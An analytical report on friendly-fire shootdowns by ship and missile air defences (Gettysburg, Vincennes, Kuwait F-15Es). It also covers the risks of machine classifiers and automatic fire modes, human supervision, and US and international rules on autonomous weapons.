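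The ship's IFF had been failing for weeks. According to TWZ, the display sometimes showed out-of-date replies or failed to show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that succeeded Mode 4. At other times, the system did not match IFF replies with the tracks the ships shared over a separate network. A jet could therefore send a valid reply and still appear on the ship's screens as if it had sent none. The known faults in this case were on the ship, whereas the Tornado's failure to reply probably began with a fault in the aircraft.

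The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and that its members did not know about the IFF malfunction.

A hypothetical calculation shows how a fault in a ship's identification equipment weakens the evidence from a missing reply. Suppose that, with working equipment, the ship receives no reply from 2% of friendly aircraft and none from any attacker. A missing reply then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.02 = 50 in favour of the contact being hostile. If a fault makes the ship lose half of all valid replies, 51% of friendly aircraft appear silent and the ratio falls to about 2. If the other evidence gives odds of one to ten that a contact is hostile, a missing reply raises those odds to five to one with working equipment, but only to about one to five with the fault.

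| What the crew assumes about the IFF | Likelihood ratio of a missing reply | Probability that the contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| It is working | 50 | 83% |
| It loses half of all replies | about 2 | 16% |

The contact and the display are the same in both rows. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will be far too confident that the aircraft is an enemy.

Other equipment that could have corrected the mistake was also unreliable. Investigators listed a problem with the jets' Link 16 reports of position and identity among the ship's deficiencies. The three-hour outage had ended more than two hours before the shots, so it can't explain them by itself. A radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and did not restore it until shortly before firing, which may have left the crew with little radar history of the approaching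 jets.

Poor planning and lack of practice made these faults more dangerous. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. It was in charge of the group's air defence but took no part in planning that day's strikes. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but the commander responsible for air and missile defence had not fully approved it and some units never received it. When commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence, the Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to object.

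In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or went unheard. The second launch came about a minute after the first, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented it. A later order could still have mattered for a third jet, which the crew had targeted but did not fire on.

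The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. Navy officials said that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident.

A trained classifier might have helped the crew check their identification of the aircraft. The Red Sea fighting produced many real attacks recorded by modern sensors, which developers rarely have. Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023, and TWZ reports that over 30 American warships were involved in the fighting. Friendly examples were even easier to get, because jets land on a carrier every day it conducts flight operations.

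The tracks of returning jets and anti-ship missiles should differ in speed. An F/A-18 slows to about 70 metres per second to land, whereas a typical subsonic anti-ship missile flies at well over 200. A classifier trained on both kinds of track might have recognized a jet that was already slowing down. The classifier would have had more trouble further out, where a returning jet flies faster, and the reduced radar coverage could have left it with a very short track.

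Launching a missile can also change the evidence. The crew of the second F/A-18 lit the afterburners to escape the missile. If a program had reclassified the jet at that moment, the hard acceleration might have made it seem less like an aircraft about to land.

The IFF faults would have affected a classifier as they did the crew. If its developers had trained it on data from working equipment, it would have treated the missing replies as strong evidence that the jets were not friendly. Labelling such faults separately in the training data, as Nagy recommends, helps only if the ship's software can detect them. It could do so by monitoring all friendly aircraft together. If 20 jets that had been replying all stop within a minute, the fault is probably on the ship. An intermittent fault that affects one jet at a time would be harder to detect.

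The recordings from that night could also introduce errors into training data. If developers used the ship's identifications as labels, an F/A-18 preparing to land would be labelled as a cruise missile.

### An airliner reported as descending

On 3 July 1988 another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was neutral rather than friendly, but the case contrasts usefully with that of the Gettysburg because the Vincennes had correct data on the aircraft's altitude.

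The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Crew members mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing the whole time, inside a civil air corridor and transmitting a civil transponder code.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the data played a major part. Once crew members had decided the aircraft was attacking, they apparently misread information that contradicted this.

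A classifier connected directly to the tracking system would have received the correct altitudes without relying on anyone's spoken report. It might have recognized an ordinary airliner's climb, one of the most common profiles in civil air traffic. A much simpler aid might have been enough, such as an arrow next to the altitude to show whether an aircraft was climbing. The crew had to work this out by comparing successive readings.

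One of the crew's mistakes could also have affected a classifier. An operator noted a military IFF code for the airliner, but investigators thought the reply may have come from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's equipment was still querying the area around the airport after the airliner had left. If the system had attached that code to the airliner's track, a classifier would have received conflicting evidence, a climb that suggested an airliner and a military code. Its output would have depended on how often its training data contained wrongly matched codes.

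### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). All six crew members ejected and survived.

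"Air defences" can mean ground-based missiles or fighters, and Kuwait has both, including Patriot batteries. Early rumours pointed to a ground-based system. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on three people familiar with initial reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources and said that at least one F/A-18 was believed responsible. The *Journal*'s and the magazine's sources may have relied on the same initial reports, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

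The physical evidence also fits an attack by a pursuing fighter. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* describes an aircraft that had lost both tail fins and seemed to be burning at the rear, damage consistent with a missile arriving from behind. However, a ground-launched missile can also hit an aircraft from behind if it is flying away. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* describes the fighter explanation as plausible given the damage but unconfirmed.

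By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) was stating as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. On 5 October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed them as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait, without identifying who fired. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in September that public information had not fully explained the misidentification. A Kuwaiti fighter is therefore the most likely culprit, but neither government appears to have published findings that confirm it.

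Much less is known about why it happened. The public accounts do not establish whether the F-15Es' transponders were working, whether the Kuwaiti side had the right codes or whether a controller had declared the jets hostile. If a fighter pilot fired, he may have relied on his radar, on an order or on what he could see in the early morning light. Iran has flown F-14s and MiG-29s, which have twin tail fins like the F-15, but nothing published shows that anyone mistook the F-15Es for either type.

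If the problem was recognition, a type classifier could have been unusually useful. Iran has no F-15s, while the United States and several of its partners in the region do, so an aircraft correctly recognized as an F-15 was almost certainly not Iranian. In the Su-27 example, by contrast, both sides flew the same type. A pursuing fighter would also have been well placed to measure engine modulation.

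The developers of a Kuwaiti classifier would need signatures of American F-15Es carrying the bombs, missiles and fuel tanks they use in combat. The United States might not want to share these signatures, since a leak would help an enemy recognize the aircraft. The developers might then have only signatures recorded during exercises, when the jets may carry different loads. If a controller had ordered the pilot to attack, showing the correct aircraft type on the pilot's display would have helped only if the pilot trusted it enough to question the order.

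The loss of three aircraft together also matters for estimating risk. If a classifier misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of it misclassifying three in a row is one in a billion. But jets on the same mission often fly similar profiles with similar loads, and they may share faulty codes. If each further jet has a 90% chance of being misclassified when the one before it was, the chance of misclassifying all three is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 1,200.

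Friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es that American forces had lost in the war by October. The fourth was shot down over Iran in April. Its pilot had already ejected over Kuwait from one of the three jets hit by friendly fire, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reports that another American fighter is thought to have shot down a US Air Force F-16 on 4 December. If so, an ally's unfamiliarity with American aircraft can't explain every such loss.

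## When a classification can lead to automatic fire

A wrong label can cause harm only when a person or a program acts on it. A crew can run a missile battery in a mode where a hostile label is only information for an operator, or in one where it leads to a launch unless somebody intervenes within seconds.

### One false hostile in four modes

Suppose a friendly fighter with a failed transponder is flying fast towards its base, and the classifier in a nearby missile battery labels it hostile. The fighter is on the battery's list of expected flights, but it is a few minutes early and the software has not matched the aircraft to its entry. An operator who looked at the list would probably recognize the fighter.

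If the classifier only gives *advice to an operator*, the label appears on a screen but triggers no action. To destroy the fighter, the operator has to believe the label, assign a launcher and order the launch. The operator can look at the list before any of these steps.

With *fire after human approval*, the software assigns the launcher, calculates the interception and prompts the operator to approve. Patriot's semi-automatic mode works this way, according to Hawley. The operator's approval is now the only step between the label and the launch, but the system still does not fire at the fighter if the operator is busy with something else.

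Patriot's automatic mode is *fire unless a human objects*, so it can fire on a misclassified fighter when the operator is too busy to intervene. To prevent this, someone has to notice the track, doubt the label, find the fighter on the list and halt the engagement before the software fires.

In an unsupervised *autonomous engagement*, nobody makes a decision about this particular fighter. Only earlier arrangements can protect it, such as a rule that blocks fire near a listed flight's route, or an officer's decision to switch off automatic fire while jets are returning.

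A Patriot operator can also abort a missile in flight. At short range, the operator has perhaps ten seconds to discover a mistake that nobody noticed before the launch.

The change from approval to objection matters most, because the system then fires, instead of holding fire, when the operator does nothing. The hypothetical classifier applied to the 2003 air war raised about nine true alarms and 41 false ones. In a mass attack with equal numbers of attackers and friendly aircraft, it raised 990 true alarms and one false one. Suppose the operator fails to decide in time on 30% of the alarms in both cases.

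| Situation | Fire only after approval | Fire unless someone objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 air war | about 3 attackers not engaged | about 12 friendly aircraft fired on |
| Mass attack | 297 attackers not engaged | 0.3 friendly aircraft fired on |

Waiting for approval is far safer for friendly aircraft in a quiet phase but disastrous for the defenders in a mass attack. A crew therefore needs to change modes as the fighting changes and always know which mode the system is in. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in April 2003 either did not know which mode the system was in or had forgotten.

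### How a hundred seconds gets used up

An object that a radar first detects 30 kilometres away, flying straight at the battery at 300 metres per second, arrives in 100 seconds. The crew has much less time than that to decide:

time to decide = (D − d) / v − d / u − L − S

Here D is the distance at first detection, d the shortest distance at which an interception is still safe, v the object's speed and u the interceptor's average speed. L is the delay between the order and the launch, and S is the time the system takes to form a track and classify it. The following calculation uses invented but plausible values.

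| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Object's flight to the battery | | 100 |
| Last 6 km, too close for a safe interception | 20 | 80 |
| Interceptor's flight of 6 km at 1,000 m/s | 6 | 74 |
| Launch delay | 4 | 70 |
| Forming and classifying the track | 15 | 55 |

If an operator needs 30 seconds to check a contact's IFF replies and flight plan, 55 seconds is enough for one complete check and most of another.

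A careful crew also wants time for another shot if the first misses. The second order must come no later than 70 seconds after detection. If the crew allows five seconds to see whether the first missile has hit, the first interception must happen by 65 seconds, when the object is 10.5 kilometres away. The interceptor takes four seconds to launch and 10.5 seconds to reach the object, so the first order must come by 50.5 seconds. Tracking and classification take 15 of those seconds, which leaves about 35.

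A shorter detection range cuts decision time disproportionately, because most of the deductions stay the same. If a ridge hides the object until it is 20 kilometres away, the crew loses a third of the distance but 60% of its decision time, leaving about 22 seconds, which is too short for even one check.

For the returning fighter, 55 seconds would be enough if the crew had nothing else to do. But in a mode that fires unless someone objects, the operator may not get that long, because the software could fire as soon as it has a label, even when the battery could safely wait. A programmed wait of 30 seconds would allow one full check and still leave time for a second shot.

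### The case for automation

The calculation above covers only one object, but many can arrive together. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. That is an average of 178 drones and missiles a day, with about 24 drones for every missile.

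If 178 objects arrived evenly over a day and across a large country, each battery would have plenty of time. An attacker therefore tries to concentrate them. Suppose 72 drones and three missiles, roughly the same ratio, reach one city's defences together, first appearing 30 kilometres away. Operators have 455 seconds to decide on drones flying at 50 metres per second, so one operator can check 15 of them and five can check all 72. They have only 55 seconds for missiles flying at 300 metres per second, so each missile needs its own operator. The city needs eight operators who only check contacts, and they must divide the contacts among themselves instantly without missing any.

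The drones are slow enough for people to handle individually, but there are so many that automation is needed. A classifier that reliably separated drones from missiles within a second or two would let the operators start with the three missiles and help the battery avoid wasting its best interceptors on cheap drones. This would be a large improvement even without automatic launch.

A single ballistic missile, by contrast, can be too fast. For one travelling at 1,500 metres per second from 30 kilometres away, the formula gives minus nine seconds, so the battery needs an earlier warning as well as a fast decision. Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. He also accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which so many ballistic missiles arrive that operators could be overwhelmed if they tried to control every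 engagement.

Human control has also failed under such pressure. Kuwaiti defenders shot down the three American F-15Es during a mixed attack by aircraft, missiles and drones. If the reports that a Kuwaiti fighter fired are right, a pilot was probably involved in the decision. The Gettysburg's captain also decided for himself to shoot. Neither case shows that a classifier would have done better, but a fair comparison has to include the mistakes people make when tired, rushed or misinformed.

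A hostile label is also more likely to be correct during a mass attack than in a quiet period. And shooting down a small drone wrongly labelled hostile usually destroys equipment without killing a crew. Automatic fire is therefore easiest to justify against very fast missiles and slow drones, in airspace with few crewed aircraft.

The Ukrainian figures don't show how much automation the defenders need, because they cover weapons launched, not the contacts crews had to judge or the mistakes they made. CSIS also argues for more autonomy in American forces, and it does not compare the errors of automated and human defenders.

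### Supervising a system that is usually right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and had not trained its crews enough to oversee it.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that classification problems caused near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no aircraft was lost and the Army came away confident. By 2003 it expected crews to trust the system without question.

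After 1991 the Army also reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley describes training that aimed to certify people for the duty roster and relied on drills with a known right answer. Crew members then moved to other jobs before they became proficient. He writes that such training makes operators brittle in the same sense as the software.

A crew that practises on 200 alarms, all of them true, learns to fire whenever the system raises an alarm. Its training included no friendly aircraft that looked like an attacker. The same gap in a classifier's training data leads it to treat a friendly feint as an attack.

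Better training can't fully solve the problem of supervising an automated system. A supervisor who only watches has to work out what is in the sky when something goes wrong, whereas an operator who controls every engagement already knows. The supervisor is also slower to notice the problem and act on it. Long periods in which the system is right encourage people to skip checks. Hawley says it is unreasonable to expect people to reliably supervise a complex automated system, and that a badly trained crew makes such a system fully automatic in practice. He adds that commanders have often claimed to have "positive human control" when they had little more than "a warm body" at the console.

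After 2003, the Army added oversight of engagement decisions, accepted that the system can be wrong and taught crews how to question its classifications. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when the tests departed from the script.

His account is almost ten years old and gives no figures for how often crews caught or missed the system's mistakes, so it can't show how well today's crews perform. But the problem he describes gets harder as classifiers improve. If a classifier wrongly labels one friendly aircraft a year as hostile in a battery's area, the battery's operators may finish their tour without seeing a false hostile, or may see their first one in combat.

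### When crews hold fire during a real attack

After the second friendly aircraft was lost in 2003, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller for each launch. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request. In the example with 55 seconds to decide, a one-minute call for permission would take too long. The restriction appears to have done no harm, but only because no more ballistic missiles came.

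Crews can also start to disbelieve alarms without being ordered to. If 82% of alarms are false, as with the hypothetical classifier in the 2003 air war, there is a 37% chance (0.82^5) that a crew's first five alarms are all false. The crew would be sensible to check all five, but may well be slower to act on the sixth as a result.

Even an attentive supervisor can do more harm than good if the system makes fewer mistakes than the supervisor. Suppose an operator stops 80% of the engagements against friendly aircraft but also stops 2% of those against attackers.

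| Situation | Friendly aircraft saved | Attackers mistakenly spared |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 air war, 9 true and 41 false alarms | 33 | 0.2 |
| Mass attack, 990 true alarms and 1 false | 0.8 | 20 |

In the first situation the operator is essential. In the second, the operator saves less than one friendly aircraft on average but lets 20 attackers through. Hawley warns against both this kind of distrust and excessive trust, and wants crews to learn from experience which situations the system handles well.

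### When every battery runs the same model

An air force that has a good classifier will want to install it everywhere. Suppose 20 batteries track the same friendly aircraft, and each has a 0.1% chance of declaring it hostile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one battery gets it wrong is about 2%, and the chance that all 20 do is practically zero. If the batteries all run the same model on nearly the same data, the chance that all 20 get it wrong is close to 0.1%.

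The average number of false labels is the same in both cases, 0.02 per aircraft. Suppose, as a check, that a battery may fire only when a neighbour has also declared the aircraft hostile. If the batteries' errors were independent, they would coincide only once in a million aircraft. If both batteries used the same model, they would tend to make the same errors, so the rule would hardly help, and the crews might take the second label as confirmation.

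When batteries use the same model, a single error can also affect a whole group of aircraft. If the model misreads fighters carrying a new fuel tank, every such fighter is in danger near every battery from the first day. An attacker who finds a profile that one battery ignores can use it against all of them.

In practice, the errors would not always coincide, because radars in different places detect an aircraft from different angles. A network that merges their detections into one shared track reduces that variation, since every battery then classifies the same data.

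Systems without machine learning can also share faults. The software problem with the Gettysburg's IFF also affected other ships, and every Patriot battery with the same broad missile criteria could have mistaken a descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. One advantage of a common system is that a single correction can repair it everywhere. To limit the damage from a bad update, an air force could install each update in a few batteries first. It could also give neighbouring batteries models trained on different data, although all of them will fail on the new fuel tank if nobody has recordings of it.

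### What each safeguard stops

The quickest way to save the returning fighter would be to check its track against independent evidence of identity. Software can compare a track with the flight list in a fraction of a second, and can block automatic fire if the track roughly matches an entry or has recently given a valid encrypted reply. This corrects the classifier's mistakes with information the classifier didn't have. It can't save a jet that is on an unlisted mission and isn't replying. If the match is too loose, it may also protect an attacker who follows a friendly jet home. If many known friendly aircraft stop replying at once, the software should stop firing automatically until someone has found the fault.

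Letting the classifier abstain would not protect the fighter, because the fighter's type is familiar and the classifier is confident. Abstention protects unfamiliar aircraft, such as an ally's new drone, but only if the software treats "unknown" as a reason not to fire. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at unknowns, so the automatic mode needs a stricter rule than the crew's. Some unfamiliar aircraft will still get a confident wrong label. An enemy's new drone can also get through while the system waits for a person to identify it.

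Restricting where automatic fire is allowed can prevent more false alarms than improving the classifier. Suppose the coalition of 2003 had allowed it only in airspace that 99% of its own flights avoided, and all nine missiles had crossed that airspace. The hypothetical classifier would then have raised 0.4 false alarms instead of 41, and 96% of its alarms would have been right instead of 18%. Developers would have to cut the classifier's false-hostile rate a hundredfold to get the same result without the restriction. But a damaged jet may have to cross the restricted airspace, and the airspace around a friendly air base, where the Tornado was lost, can't be closed to friendly aircraft. Attackers may also come from another direction.

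A commander can also limit automatic fire to certain classes of target. Ballistic missiles are the obvious choice, since no friendly aircraft flies like one. This prevents most classification errors, but it did not save the F/A-18 in April 2003, because the limit applied only to the targets the software could select, not to what the interceptor's seeker then found.

Before deployment, testers can measure brittleness by running the classifier on recordings from a radar and a military operation that are absent from the training data. A collapse in accuracy would reveal the problem before crews use the system, but a good result is weaker evidence, because the next operation may differ from both the training and test data. No affordable test can prove that the false-hostile rate is very low. Hawley's reports of failures in unscripted tests suggest that testing should include real crews facing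 situations they haven't rehearsed. He also criticizes the Pentagon for leaving most evaluation until a system is nearly finished, when a redesign would take too much time and money.

A log cannot save the first aircraft shot down by mistake, but it can help protect later ones if it records the radar data, the IFF queries and replies, the model version, its output and each action by the crew. Records of alarms that did not lead to a launch are especially useful because such alarms are far more common than shoot-downs. If the Army had systematically recorded its near misses in 1991, it might have had a warning 12 years before the Tornado was lost. A battery can collect such data safely by running a new classifier without connecting it to the launchers and counting how many friendly flights it would have declared hostile. The records are reliable only if someone later establishes what each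 aircraft was.

Human approval helps when the operator knows something the classifier doesn't, for example that a strike group is due back early. It adds little if the operator sees only the classifier's label or has three seconds to respond. It also doesn't correct flaws in data they both rely on, such as missing IFF replies. Commanders can test whether approval works by secretly inserting tracks falsely labelled hostile into exercises. If operators approve fire on 45 out of 50, the approval step is stopping only 10% of these errors.

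These safeguards can also fail together. A jet with a power failure may not answer the IFF check, may be too late to match its entry in the flight list, and may stray off its route into the closed zone. Testers need to include such cases deliberately.

### Directive 3000.09 and the rules in late 2026

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes a battery that fires unless a human stops it, as well as one that nobody supervises.

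The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise that judgement by allowing automatic fire in one sector for an hour. When the directive was released in 2023, Breaking Defense reported that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

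Weapons covered by the directive must pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who uses countermeasures. They must keep engagements within the time and area the commander intended. Later changes require further testing to check that safety features still work, and new weights for a trained classifier seem to count as such a change.

Most autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend crewed bases or vessels against sudden or mass attacks and target equipment, not people. Patriot and Aegis seem to qualify in their automatic modes. They still have to meet the directive's other requirements, and without the senior reviews, testing and crew training matter more.

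The 2023 edition may soon be replaced. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian report based on *The Washington Post*, says no new edition had appeared by the end of September. None seems to have appeared by early December either, so the 2023 text still applies.

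One dispute about the update is over definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and recommends tightening the existing terms. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, even if it is not part of any one weapon. This would change little for a single Patriot battery, which already includes the software that chooses its targets. It could matter a great deal for a network that classifies tracks for 20 batteries, because the shared classifier would then need its own tests and reviews.

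A second dispute concerns how fast to approve new equipment. On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, and he later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov), officials must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a system, and must give a signed explanation if they reject a request. They are to grant interim approvals when tests indicate "low or manageable risk". The memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged, according to the department's statement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer).

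The memo also bars the services from repeating the safety review of a weapon whose configuration and use case are unchanged, unless a "material change" has made it riskier. That is reasonable for a launcher or a gun, which works much the same at any base, but a classifier can fail when only its surroundings change. If officials treat a move from a flat coast to a mountain valley as the same use case, or retrained weights as the same configuration, they could skip the review that would have found the problem. The wording also allows them to treat either as a material change and repeat the review. The memo does address one of Hawley's concerns, since it counts a delivered system as a success only once trained operators can use it lawfully and safely.

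An April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement is consistent with Patriot's automatic mode only if "AI" excludes older software with fixed rules. The doctrine governs the choice of targets in general, so it doesn't by itself change how an air-defence crew may fire.

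O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that US Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The effect of such a rule on air defence would depend on whether switching on an automatic mode counts as exercising that authority, or whether someone must authorize each launch.

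International talks have not produced a binding rule. In September, American and Russian diplomats got several requirements removed from a draft UN text, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays reporting from *The Washington Post*. One would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. Another would have required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and a classifier that fails on a new radar might not have met that requirement.

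In November the countries agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Under that proposal, whether an automatic battery is legal could depend on how well its developers can show what its classifier does with aircraft that were not in its training data.
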